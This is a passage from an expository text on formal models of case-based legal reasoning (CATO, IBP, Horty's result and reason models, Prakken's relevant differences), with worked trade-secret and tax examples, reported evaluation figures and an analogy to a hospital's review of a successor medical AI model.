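Roth works through one distinction in several settings. In the precedent, the plaintiff took security measures and won. In the new case, the plaintiff took none, so the defendant can distinguish the precedent. How much the distinction matters depends on what else happened in the two cases.

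Suppose first that the new plaintiff had a nondisclosure agreement. The plaintiff can concede that the security measures are missing but argue that they mattered only as evidence of efforts to maintain secrecy, which the agreement also shows. The agreement *substitutes* for the measures, so the two cases are alike in showing such efforts.

Now suppose that there was no such agreement, but that the plaintiff in the precedent had waived confidentiality. The waiver blocks the support that the security measures gave, so that plaintiff won without good evidence of efforts to maintain secrecy. The new plaintiff can therefore argue that lacking the measures can't make much difference. The waiver in the precedent *cancels* the distinction.

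If neither of these applies, the defendant can emphasise the distinction. The new plaintiff has no evidence of any effort to keep the secret, so the cases differ on that whole concern, not only on security measures. The contrast is stronger if the first plaintiff also had a nondisclosure agreement, or if the new plaintiff signed a waiver.

Cancellation can also deal with a new weakness. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a precedent in which the plaintiff had taken security measures and won even though the information could be reverse-engineered. The new case has both factors, but the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders. The defendant can use the disclosures as a distinction. But if the outsiders had to keep the information confidential, the plaintiff can cite that restriction to cancel the disclosures.

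In the six-factor example, the plaintiff can play down both distinctions between $F_1$ and $c_1$ in the same ways. The new plaintiff can't show deception but can show bribery, which the defendant would rather not mention, and both bear on whether the defendant used improper means. The new product can be reverse-engineered, but the information in $c_1$ could be obtained elsewhere, and the plaintiff there still won. Both facts raise much the same worry about the information's value.

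The defendant who cites $c_2$ has a harder time. Reverse engineering can stand in for "obtainable elsewhere", but the new plaintiff took security measures, and the plaintiff in $c_2$ had nothing to support a claim of secrecy. The defendant's best answer is probably that the new plaintiff told 20 outsiders, which is evidence against reasonable efforts. A lawyer might conclude that $c_1$ is the better guide, but CATO would not output that conclusion.

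*Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases* (Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2011) recasts CATO's style of reasoning as argumentation schemes, which are standard patterns of argument with standard ways to attack them.

### The test for a significant distinction

A distinction is *significant* if the side that relies on it can emphasise it and the other side can't play it down. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* defines these conditions precisely enough for a program to check them. Suppose factor $f$ favours side $s$ and is present in only one of the two cases. A factor gives a concern *effective support* if every link on the path between them is strong, or if the path contains a weak link but no opposing factor in the same case blocks it. Let $A(f)$ be the set of concerns and issues that $f$ effectively supports. Then:

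- one side can emphasise $f$ if, for some concern in $A(f)$, the other case has no factor that gives $s$ effective support
- the opposing side can play $f$ down if, for some concern in $A(f)$, the other case does have such a factor.

A factor can meet both conditions because it may bear on several concerns, and the other case may have a substitute factor for one concern but not for another. The distinction is then open to argument but not significant.

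Exactly one of the two conditions holds for any single concern, so the test can be simplified. A distinction is significant when $f$ effectively supports at least one concern and the other case gives side $s$ no effective support on *any* concern in $A(f)$.

How far up the hierarchy we look for substitutes makes a large difference. If we go high enough, any two factors for the plaintiff serve the same concern, that the plaintiff should win. CATO has rules to prevent substitutions based on such a broad concern. Roth reports that the concern an arguer uses must normally have a direct link to individual factors. This excludes most of the top-level issues, which would give parallels too broad to convince anyone. In Bench-Capon's family analogy, a factor can stand in for its sibling, but the distinction is significant if the other case offers only cousins.

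*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* is more permissive about what counts as a substitute. In one of its examples, the distinction is that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. The other case lacks this factor, but its defendant used invasive techniques to get the information. The two factors reach a common issue only by separate routes, so they are at most cousins. The study still counts the invasive techniques as a substitute, so the distinction is not significant.

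The narrower rule seems better for safety review. Suppose the developer of the hospital's successor model replaces the pharmacist's check with software that stops any order outside the normal dose range. The developer can reasonably argue that the software is a substitute, because both catch harmful doses before they reach a patient. The reviewer would still have to ask whether the software catches the same errors. But if the developer instead offers more careful selection of training data, that has little in common with the pharmacist's check except that both make the system safer. If that similarity were enough, a developer could replace any safeguard with any other.

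### Arguments for both sides, and no verdict

HYPO and CATO both produce arguments for each side without choosing a winner. Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain that after the rebuttal, the user has to decide whether the remaining distinctions are weighty enough to justify a different outcome. Even a significant distinction is a good argument against following the precedent but does not settle the outcome.

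This was deliberate. Roth quotes Ashley's view that the law has no weighting scheme or function that yields "the right answer" when factors compete. Bench-Capon adds two reasons for not fitting a statistical dividing line between the plaintiffs' cases and the defendants': lawyers don't reason that way, and fitting the line would have taken hundreds or even thousands of cases, but HYPO had only 33. A safety reviewer will usually have far fewer accepted systems than that to compare, so the second reason applies even more strongly.

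Because the programs name no winner, the first test of CATO was whether it could teach people to argue. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven set out to test whether a tutoring program can teach complex argument by generating examples when students ask for them. The controlled experiment mentioned earlier, in which CATO matched an accomplished instructor on basic skills, suggests that it can. In another test, graders marked CATO's own answers without knowing that a program had written them. According to AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, a summary of the 1997 evaluation, CATO was among the best in the class on argument skills but below average at writing legal memos. According to the same summary, the evaluation doesn't cover how CATO's designers arrived at the factor hierarchy. This is a serious omission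 for anyone building a hierarchy for another field, since every judgement about significance depends on the hierarchy.

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley later adapted CATO to predict outcomes. Their program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), divides a dispute into issues that match what a plaintiff has to prove: value, secrecy, and misappropriation, either by improper means or by breach of a confidential relationship. IBP works out which side the factors favour on each issue and then combines the answers.

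The "knock-out" factors mentioned earlier come from IBP. Each one raises its side's chance of winning by at least 80 per cent over the baseline, while a weak factor raises it by less than 20 per cent. IBP won't treat an issue as raised if only weak factors bear on it.

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 184 trade secrets cases, together with versions of the older programs that they had adapted to make predictions. Bench-Capon reports these results:

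| Program | Correct, out of all 184 cases | Cases with no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.8% | 1 |
| CATO | 77% | 22 |
| HYPO | 67.9% | 50 |

The best of the machine-learning programs in the test, which learned rules from the cases, reached 88 per cent. Bench-Capon considers the comparison a little unfair to HYPO and CATO, which were not designed to make predictions. HYPO's score is low mostly because it left some cases open. When it made a prediction, it was right 93.3 per cent of the time. A reviewer might well prefer a method that leaves difficult cases open to one that always gives an answer.

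Bench-Capon and Atkinson use this evaluation to argue for comparing cases one issue at a time. They report that IBP reached a prediction in 99.5 per cent of cases, while a system that compared whole cases did so in only 73.1 per cent. When cases are compared by issue, a precedent can settle, for example, whether there was a confidential relationship even if the cases differ on the value of the information. The reviewer could likewise find that an earlier acceptance settles whether the successor gives accurate dosing advice but not whether it can safely place orders.

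These historical figures overstate how well such a program would do with a new dispute, because people had identified the factors by reading judicial opinions, which judges write once they know who has won. Brüninghaus and Ashley also built a program, SMILE, to find the factors in the text automatically, and it performed considerably worse than IBP did with factors that people had supplied.

### Language models and significant distinctions

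*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, published in October 2025, tests whether language models can apply CATO's rules when someone has already done the work of describing the cases. The researchers generated pairs of artificial trade secrets cases, each with four factors, and gave the models the factor lists, the definitions and, where needed, the hierarchy. A conventional program computed the correct answers. There were three tasks, each with 253 pairs:

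1. List all the distinctions between the two cases.
2. Take one distinction and decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the opponent could play it down.
3. List all the significant distinctions.

An answer counted only if it was entirely correct. All six models scored 100 per cent on the first task. They did much worse on the third:

| Model | One distinction (task 2) | All significant distinctions (task 3) |
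|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Some of this drop comes from the marking, since a model that judges three distinctions correctly and one incorrectly gets no credit on the third task. But the marking can't explain all of GPT-5's drop. If GPT-5 judged each distinction correctly 92 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right in about 72 per cent of pairs with four distinctions. For pairs with eight distinctions, the most that two cases with four factors each can have, the figure would be about 52 per cent. GPT-5 got all of them right in only 23 per cent of pairs, so doing the whole analysis at once seems to have caused errors that it didn't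 make on single distinctions.

In the example with the identical products, gpt-oss-120b wrongly called the distinction significant. It looked for a substitute in the other case and found none, because it overlooked the route from invasive techniques to the shared issue. One substitute is enough to defeat a distinction, so missing one route can reverse the answer.

The researchers also say that models consistently used more computation on the answers they got wrong. GPT-5, for example, averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens for wrong answers to the second task and 3,081 for right ones. But in the researchers' own figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both the second and third tasks. Where the pattern does hold, the most likely reason is that harder problems take longer and also produce more mistakes. It isn't evidence that shorter reasoning would have helped,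 and the Qwen model that didn't reason before answering got nothing right on the third task.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The study also covers only one area of law, and its artificial cases don't require finding factors in real documents. The conventional program solved every problem, which may be the more useful result for a reviewer. Once people have agreed on the factors and the hierarchy, ordinary software can check which distinctions are significant, so a language model isn't needed.

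## When a precedent forces the next decision

HYPO and CATO supply arguments and leave the decision to a person, but sometimes a precedent forces the decision. If one plaintiff won with weak evidence, and the next has the same evidence and more, a court that respects the first decision has to find for the second plaintiff too. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, Latin for "all the more so". Horty's result model, published in 2011, turns it into a test for comparing two lists of factors.

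### The result model

Suppose side $s$ won a precedent $c$. The precedent forces a decision for $s$ in a new fact situation $F$ if two conditions hold:

- $F$ has every factor for $s$ that the precedent had
- $F$ has no factor against $s$ that the precedent lacked.

In symbols:

$$pro(c) \subseteq F^{s} \quad \text{and} \quad F^{\bar{s}} \subseteq con(c)$$

The first court found that the winner's factors together outweighed the loser's. If a new case has all the factors that favored the winner and no additional factors for the loser, a different decision would contradict that finding. The new court doesn't need to know how much any single factor weighed. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, call this condition two-way monotonicity. Once a set of factors has an outcome, adding factors for that outcome or removing factors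 against it can't change the outcome.

Prakken restates the test using the set of distinctions from the previous section. He calls them relevant differences and writes the set as $D(c, f)$, where $f$ is the new case together with a proposed outcome. Whichever outcome is proposed, the set contains the factors favoring the precedent's winner that the new case lacks and the factors favoring the precedent's loser that the new case adds.

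Prakken proves that a decision for $s$ is forced exactly when the case base contains a precedent $c$, won by $s$, for which $D(c, f)$ is empty. Since $D(c, f)$ is the union of two sets, it is empty exactly when both are. The first set is empty when $pro(c) \subseteq F^{s}$ and the second when $F^{\bar{s}} \subseteq con(c)$, which are the two conditions of the result model.

This is little more than a restatement, but it makes disputes easy to conduct. Anyone who claims that an earlier decision binds has to produce a precedent with an empty list of differences, and anyone who disagrees has to name a difference that belongs on the list. The precedent also has to pass the test on its own. The result model gives no way to combine a precedent that differs from the new case only in its security measures with another that differs only in its disclosures.

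### The trade secrets example

The two precedents and the undecided case from the earlier sections look like this side by side:

| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived ($\pi_1$) | yes | | |
| Bribed ($\pi_2$) | | yes | yes |
| Security measures ($\pi_3$) | yes | | yes |
| Obtainable elsewhere ($\delta_1$) | yes | yes | |
| Reverse-engineerable ($\delta_2$) | | | yes |
| Disclosed to outsiders ($\delta_3$) | yes | yes | yes |
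| **Winner** | plaintiff | defendant | undecided |

The precedent $c_1$ forces a win for the plaintiff only if the new case includes both deception and security measures, and the defendant has no factors beyond "obtainable elsewhere" and "disclosed to outsiders". $F_1$ meets neither condition because it lacks the plaintiff factor $\pi_1$ and adds the defendant factor $\delta_2$, so $D(c_1, F_1) = \{\pi_1, \delta_2\}$.

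For $c_2$ to force a win for the defendant, the information must be obtainable elsewhere, the plaintiff must have disclosed it, and no factor other than bribery may favor the plaintiff. $F_1$ does not meet these conditions either, since $D(c_2, F_1) = \{\delta_1, \pi_3\}$. Neither precedent binds the court, so it may decide either way.

The plaintiff would have to win if the defendant had also deceived the plaintiff and nobody could reverse-engineer the product, because $D(c_1, F_1)$ would then be empty. The defendant would have to win if the plaintiff had taken no security measures and the information had been obtainable elsewhere, because $c_2$ would then bind. Making only one change from either pair would leave the case open.

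Six factors allow 64 fact situations. Precedent $c_1$ fixes three factors (deception and security measures present, reverse engineering absent) and leaves three free, so it forces the outcome in $2^3 = 8$ situations. Precedent $c_2$ fixes four factors, so it forces the outcome in $2^2 = 4$. No situation appears in both groups, so the two precedents together settle 12 situations and leave 52 open. Liu and colleagues give open situations a third value, "?", meaning that either outcome would be consistent with the precedents and the judge may develop the law in either direction.

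A precedent has the widest reach when the winning side had little in its favour and much against it, because the precedent then requires the fewest factors to be present or absent in a later case. If a plaintiff won with every factor on her side, the precedent applies to very few later cases. In safety review, the acceptance with the widest reach is likewise the most lenient one on file, in which the reviewer accepted a system with the fewest safeguards and the most known hazards, and this is also the decision most likely to have been careless.

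### New precedents and new facts

Adding precedents to the case base never undoes a forced decision, because the precedent that forced it is still there. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) proves this and then shows that new facts can undo one. In its example, the plaintiff won an earlier case in which there was a bribe and every other factor was known to be absent. The new case also involves a bribe, but nobody has yet looked into the other factors. The precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff for now, but it stops binding if it turns out that the plaintiff disclosed the information during negotiations.

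A forced decision is therefore only as reliable as the search for unfavourable factors. This is another reason for the hospital's reviewer to record "known to be absent" separately from "not known".

The same paper applies the test to a hierarchy like CATO's. Precedents can then settle an intermediate concern first, and the result can count towards the final outcome. But in this version, a new precedent can undo a decision that earlier precedents had forced.

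### Extending the test to dimensions

With dimensions, a precedent won by $s$ forces a decision for $s$ if the new case is at least as favourable to $s$ on every dimension:

$$v(d, c) \leq_{s} v(d, F) \quad \text{for every dimension } d$$

$D(c, f)$ now contains each dimension, paired with its value in the precedent, on which the new case falls short of this. If two values can't be compared, that also counts as a relevant difference. Prakken keeps four of the six features as simple yes-or-no entries, with the values 1 and 0, and gives a range to the other two:

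| | $c_1$ (plaintiff won) | $c_2$ (defendant won) | $F_1$ | Worse for the plaintiff than $c_1$? | Worse for the defendant than $c_2$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | 1 | 0 | 0 | **yes** | no |
| Bribed | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Security measures | visitors restricted | minimal | access controlled | **yes** | **yes** |
| Obtainable elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | **yes** |
| Reverse-engineerable | 0 | 0 | 1 | **yes** | no |
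| Disclosures | 10 | 5 | 20 | **yes** | no |

$F_1$ now has four relevant differences from $c_1$ and two from $c_2$, so it is still open. (Prakken's own lists for this example are shorter, with deception and security measures for $c_1$ and only security measures for $c_2$. Applying his definition to all six features gives the sets in the table.)

A finer description can remove a binding precedent by adding relevant differences, as it does here between $F_1$ and $c_1$, but it can never create one. This is because a case that is at least as strong on a fine scale is also at least as strong on any coarser version of that scale. A reviewer who records exact test scores will therefore find fewer binding precedents than one who records only "passed". A developer who wants an old acceptance to carry over has a reason to prefer the coarser record.

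### Why a similarity score gives different answers

The obvious alternative is to count the factors two cases share. Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent with ten factors. Six favoured the plaintiff: deception, bribery, security measures, a nondisclosure agreement, identical products and a competitive advantage for the defendant. Four favoured the defendant: the information was obtainable elsewhere, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret and waived confidentiality. Two new plaintiffs cite the precedent.

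| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's factors | all six except deception | all six |
| Defendant's factors | all four | none |
| Factors shared with the precedent | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Relevant differences | deception | none |
| Does the precedent bind? | no | yes |

Case A looks almost identical to the precedent, but the court is free to decide it either way, because the deception may have been decisive. Case B looks less similar only because its plaintiff has none of the first plaintiff's weaknesses. If we added the seven other factors for the plaintiff in CATO's list, B would share only 6 of the 17 factors found in either case, but the precedent would still bind the court.

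Giving the factors different weights doesn't solve this. A large weight on deception would lower A's score, but as long as every mismatch lowers the score, B still loses points for each weakness it lacks. If we stopped subtracting points for differences that help the winner, the score would just be a weighted count of $D$. We would also need a cut-off, and any cut-off that lets a case pass despite a relevant difference assumes that the remaining factors outweigh that difference, which no court has decided.

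The hospital's successor model resembles Case A, because it has most of the accepted model's features but not the pharmacist's check. A version of the accepted model with fewer functions and the same safeguards would resemble Case B. Its developer could argue that the earlier acceptance binds the reviewer, but that argument would not establish whether the reduced version is also safer.

Similarity scores have the advantage of always giving an answer. *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis, combines the two methods because a fortiori reasoning alone leaves a significant number of cases undecided. A reviewer could do the same, provided the file records which method produced each answer, because a binding precedent justifies a very different amount of further checking from one that is only the closest available.

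### Precedents with opposite outcomes

Prakken proves that when two precedents have opposite outcomes and both have relevant differences from the new case, neither set of differences contains the other. So if neither $c_1$ nor $c_2$ binds, we can't use set inclusion to choose the one that differs less from the new case.

A factor that favours the plaintiff can be a relevant difference from $c_1$, which the plaintiff won, only if the new case lacks it, and from $c_2$, which the defendant won, only if the new case has it. The reverse is true of factors that favour the defendant. So no factor can be in both sets of differences, and two non-empty sets with nothing in common can't contain one another.

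With dimensions, the same feature can be a difference from both precedents. In the table above, this happens with security measures, because $F_1$ falls between $c_1$ and $c_2$. But each entry in $D$ includes the precedent's value, so the two entries differ and Prakken's result still holds.

Counting the differences would produce an arbitrary ranking, because the result depends on how the same facts are represented. Using factors, $F_1$ has two relevant differences from each precedent, a tie. Using dimensions, it has four from $c_1$ and two from $c_2$, which favours the defendant. Someone has to judge how much the differences matter, and the earlier decisions in this example don't settle that.

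Inclusion is more useful among precedents with the same outcome. Suppose two earlier plaintiffs both showed deception and security measures and won. The first won even though her product was reverse-engineerable, while the second had no factors against her. A new plaintiff can show deception but took no security measures, and her product is reverse-engineerable. Her case differs from the first precedent only in the security measures, but from the second in the reverse engineering as well, so she should cite the first.

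Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *Case-based argumentation for explanation*, use this ranking to choose precedents that explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. They find that it leaves many ties. In case bases of 500, the average case had between 9 and 106 equally good precedents, depending on the data set. They conclude that the method needs further criteria for choosing among tied precedents.

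### Does so strict a test decide enough cases?

The natural objection to the result model is that it will hardly ever apply. In the example, two precedents left 52 of 64 situations open, and the problem grows with the number of factors. Each factor can be present or absent in the precedent and in the new case, and one of these four combinations is a relevant difference. If every factor is as likely to be present as absent, the chance that a given precedent has no relevant difference from a new case is therefore $(3/4)^n$ for $n$ factors. That is about 18 per cent for six factors, 6 per cent for ten and 0.06 per cent for CATO's 26.

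In real cases, strengths often come together, and so do weaknesses, so the features are not random. Prakken and Ratsma measured how often the test applies in three actual data sets, which describe hypothetical mushrooms (edible or poisonous), customers of a telephone company (who stayed or left) and applicants to a master's programme (admitted or refused). They treated each row in turn as the new case and all the other rows as precedents, then checked whether any precedent with the same outcome had no relevant differences from the new case.

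| Data set | Features | Such a precedent exists, 500 cases | Such a precedent exists, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 77.0% | 99.8% of 8,124 |
| Churn (telephone customers) | 21 | 62.2% | 91.5% of 7,032 |
| Admission | 7 | 92.0% | 92.0% of 500 |

With a few hundred precedents, the test already decided most cases. But different precedents can force opposite outcomes in the same case. Prakken and Ratsma call a case consistent if no precedent forces the opposite of its actual outcome. As the case base grew, it forced more decisions, including more contradictory ones. In the Churn data, 84.2 per cent of cases were consistent in the sample of 500, but only 48.4 per cent in the full set.

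Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, repeated the work on these data sets and added others. They count *landmarks*, which are cases whose outcome no other case forces. All other cases are forced towards their actual outcome, so the landmark counts give the share of forced cases. Combining that with the share of consistent cases gives limits on how many cases the precedents force towards the actual outcome and not also towards the opposite one:

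| Data set | Cases | Forced towards the actual outcome | Consistent | Forced only that way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Churn, features ordered by correlation | 7,010 | 82.0% | 59.2% | 41–59% |
| Churn, features ordered by regression | 7,010 | 14.3% | 95.6% | 10–14% |
| Admission | 500 | 82.0% | 91.2% | 73–82% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,873 | 98.5% | 8.1% | 7–8% |
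| CORELS (COMPAS relabelled by a rule) | 907 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97–98% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 99.5% | 48.5% | 48% |

The two Churn rows differ only in the method for deciding which outcome each feature favors. Prakken and Ratsma used the correlation between each feature and the outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together, and they used it for the other rows in the table. With regression, the Churn precedents contradicted one another far less often, but they forced the decision in only one case in seven instead of four in five. So the number of forced decisions can depend as much on the method for choosing each feature's direction as on the precedents.

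The correlation row for Churn also doesn't match Prakken and Ratsma's figures, which were 91.5 per cent forced and 48.4 per cent consistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute the gap in consistency to removing duplicate cases. But their version has only 22 fewer cases, so either those few cases forced hundreds of others or the two studies also differed in some other way.

### When precedents contradict one another

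The COMPAS data describe people who had been arrested and record whether they reoffended within two years. Precedent forces nearly every case towards its actual outcome, but it also forces more than nine in ten towards the opposite one. Two landmark cases cause many of these conflicts. A 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences did not reoffend, and his case forces the same outcome for about 4,000 people who seem less likely to reoffend than he did. A 49-year-old woman with no prior offences did reoffend, and her case forces that outcome for nearly 5,000 people. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that nobody should expect one person's conduct to set a precedent for anyone else's.

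They then kept only age and prior offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule found by the CORELS algorithm. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. All the contradictions disappeared, and six landmarks forced the outcomes of the other 901 cases. For example, the rule predicts that a 24-year-old with three prior offences will not reoffend, and this case forces the same outcome for everyone aged 24 or older with three or fewer prior offences.

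Even these precedents don't decide the case of an 80-year-old with four prior offences, because the oldest landmarks for reoffending are a 68-year-old with four offences and a 75-year-old with five. If age and the number of offences have no upper limit, no finite case base can settle every case, because someone could always be older than everyone in the precedents for reoffending and have more offences than anyone in the precedents against it.

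The test therefore works much better on decisions someone made by weighing the same features in the same way each time than on events nobody decided. A record of one careful reviewer's approvals and refusals might resemble the CORELS data, while a record of which systems later caused harm might be more like COMPAS.

The welfare data fail for a different reason, even though a fixed rule produced every outcome. They concern a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital has to be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. A longer distance therefore helps some applicants and hurts others, so neither ordering of the distances is right. In a version with only four features, a single refused applicant forced a refusal for every possible applicant, including everyone who qualified. Removing distance, patient type and sex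 from the full data, and adjusting the rule to match, raised consistency to 100 per cent.

Contradictions also limit what we can infer from finding a precedent with no relevant differences. Prakken and Ratsma trained a classifier on the full Churn data and looked for such a precedent for each of its predictions. They found one for 96.9 per cent of the correct predictions and 93.5 per cent of the incorrect ones. In the more consistent Admission data, the figures were 95.1 and 68.8 per cent. A reviewer who finds an accepted system that seems to bind should therefore also search for a refused system that forces the opposite decision. If the file contains only acceptances, that search can't find anything, and the precedents will look consistent even if the reviewers' judgements were not.

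These results only partly answer the objection about strictness. The data sets had hundreds or thousands of precedents, while a safety reviewer may have five. With 500 precedents and more than 20 features, the test still left between a quarter and two-fifths of the cases undecided, and with five precedents it would probably leave nearly all of them undecided. How much this matters depends on what happens to those cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues mention that the Dutch national police use the model in a system that helps people classify web shops, so a person can deal with the cases that precedents don't settle. Similarly, if no precedent binds the hospital's reviewer, the successor gets the full review it would have had anyway.

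## Binding by the reason given for a decision

The result model treats every factor on the winner's side as if the court had needed it. But courts usually explain their decisions, and the explanation often relies on only some of the facts. In Horty's reason model, from the same 2011 paper as the result model, a precedent binds through the reason its court gave. This reason is the formal counterpart of the ratio.

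### Reasons and preferences

The model adds one entry to the description of a precedent. If side $s$ won precedent $c$, then $pro(c)$ still contains all the factors for $s$, and $con(c)$ all the factors against. The new entry is the *reason* $R(c)$, which contains the factors that the court held sufficient for its decision:

$$R(c) \subseteq pro(c)$$

The reason can leave out some of the winner's factors, but the court is taken to have held that it outweighs all of the loser's factors together. This gives a preference between sets of factors. Let $X$ be a set of factors for $s$ and $Y$ a set of factors for the other side. The precedent ranks $X$ above $Y$, written $Y <_c X$, if

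$$Y \subseteq con(c) \quad \text{and} \quad R(c) \subseteq X$$

So $X$ must contain at least the winning reason, and $Y$ can contain only factors that lost to it. The preferences of a case base are those of all its precedents.

A case base is *inconsistent* if it ranks some $X$ above some $Y$ and also ranks $Y$ above $X$. For two precedents $c$ and $c'$ with opposite outcomes, this happens exactly when $R(c) \subseteq con(c')$ and $R(c') \subseteq con(c)$, that is, when each court relied only on factors that the other held to be outweighed.

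To decide a new fact situation $F$, a court picks an outcome and a reason for it. The decision for $s$ is forced if every choice that keeps the case base consistent has the outcome $s$. Fortunately, nobody has to try out all the possible reasons. Prakken proves that, in a consistent case base, a decision for $s$ is forced exactly when $s$ won some precedent $c$ for which

$$R(c) \subseteq F^{s} \quad \text{and} \quad F^{\bar{s}} \subseteq con(c)$$

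To see why, suppose there is such a precedent and the court still decides for $\bar{s}$, for a reason $R'$ taken from $F^{\bar{s}}$. The new decision ranks $R'$ above $F^{s}$. But $R'$ is part of $con(c)$ and $F^{s}$ contains $R(c)$, so the precedent ranks $F^{s}$ above $R'$, and the two decisions contradict each other. If there is no such precedent, the court can consistently decide for $\bar{s}$ by giving the whole of $F^{\bar{s}}$ as its reason, because no earlier decision ranks $F^{s}$ or any part of it above that reason.

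This test is the result model's test with $R(c)$ in place of $pro(c)$, and the same replacement in $D(c, f)$ gives the relevant differences. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the result model as the special case in which every court gives all the winner's factors as its reason. Since a reason contains only factors from that set, the reason model forces every decision that the result model forces, and usually some others.

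### The trade secrets example with reasons

Suppose the court in $c_1$ gave only the deception as its reason, so $R(c_1) = \{\pi_1\}$. The precedent now binds whenever the defendant deceived the plaintiff and has no factors in its favor beyond "obtainable elsewhere" and "disclosed to outsiders". It binds even if the plaintiff took no security measures.

For example, the result model leaves a new case with the factors $\{\pi_1, \delta_1\}$ open, but the reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff. To find for the defendant, the court would have to rank "obtainable elsewhere" above "deceived", which is the reverse of the ranking in $c_1$.

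The reason a court gives therefore changes how many of the 64 possible fact situations its decision settles:

| Precedent | Reason given | Situations settled |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | deceived, security measures (all the plaintiff's factors) | 8 |
| $c_1$ | deceived | 16 |
| $c_2$ | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed (all the defendant's factors) | 4 |
| $c_2$ | disclosed | 8 |

Prakken assumes the court in $c_2$ relied on both of the defendant's factors, while Liu and colleagues assume it relied on disclosure alone. Under Prakken's assumption, the two precedents settle 20 situations, compared with 12 in the result model. $F_1$ is still undecided because it involves no deception and its plaintiff took security measures, which the court in $c_2$ never weighed.

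### Departing from a precedent without contradicting it

When a precedent doesn't bind, the court can choose the outcome, but Horty requires its reason to leave the case base consistent.

Suppose a third case has the factors $\{\pi_1, \delta_1, \delta_2\}$: the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The court in $c_1$ never weighed reverse engineering, so the new court is free to find for the defendant. But its only reason can't be that the information was obtainable elsewhere, because the earlier court held that deception outweighs that factor. Its reason has to include reverse engineering. In the formal model, distinguishing a precedent means relying on something that the earlier court did not weigh.

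If the new court gives reverse engineering alone as its reason, its decision settles eight situations, one of which $c_2$ had already settled. The three precedents together then settle 27 of the 64 situations. If the court gives both of the defendant's factors as its reason, they settle only 23. Either way, $c_1$ stays in the case base and binds the same cases as before.

The hospital's reviewer would be under the same constraint. Suppose the hospital accepted the first system because of its results on the dosing tests, despite a known rate of wrong answers. If the successor does as well on the tests and has the same error rate, the reviewer can't refuse it because of the error rate alone. The new link to the pharmacy's ordering system could be a ground for refusal, because nobody weighed it the first time.

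### Finding the reason in an old decision

This assumes that we know the court's reason. Bench-Capon sees an advantage in the reason model constraining more cases than the result model, but he warns against reading too narrow a reason into a precedent. In his example, the plaintiff won with two factors in her favour and one against. One of her factors supported the claim itself, while the other only answered the defendant's factor. If we record the first factor alone as the reason, we imply that the court held it to outweigh the defendant's factor, a comparison the court never made.

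The hospital's file could mislead a reader in the same way. Suppose the reviewer accepted the first model because it was accurate on common drugs and because a pharmacist read every answer to catch the wrong doses the model sometimes gave for rare drugs. If someone later records accuracy on common drugs as the only reason, the reviewer will seem to have thought that this accuracy made up for the wrong doses.

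Bench-Capon would record both factors as the reason. If a later court finds for a plaintiff who has only the first factor, that court has weighed the factor on its own, and its decision is the one to cite for the narrower reason. This policy seems right for safety files too, especially because a developer who wants an acceptance to carry over benefits from the reason with the fewest factors. Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by writing down their reason when they decide.

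Sometimes a court gives two reasons and says that either would have been enough. Horty's original model allows only one reason per case, and Prakken notes that Rigoni extended it in 2015 to allow several. Entering the case twice in the original model, once with each reason, has the same effect on the preferences.

### The tax-residence example

When cases are described by dimensions, a court can also say how far a value could have fallen without changing the result. In Prakken's tax example, the taxpayer in the precedent spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of her income there. The court held that her fiscal domicile had changed, and added that a stay of 12 months is enough when 60 per cent of income is earned abroad.

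| | Months abroad | Income earned abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent (domicile changed) | 30 | 60% |
| What the court ruled sufficient | 12 | 60% |
| New case | 24 | 75% |

In the result model the precedent doesn't bind, because the new taxpayer was away for six months less than the first. This ignores what the court said about 12 months. In the reason model, we compare the new case with the ruling and not with the facts of the precedent. Formally, the ruling $R$ gives each dimension a value that is no more favourable to the winner than the actual one, and it forces a decision for $s$ if

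$$v(d, R) \leq_{s} v(d, F) \quad \text{for every dimension } d$$

Since 24 months is more than 12 and 75 per cent is more than 60, the court must find that the second taxpayer has changed domicile too.

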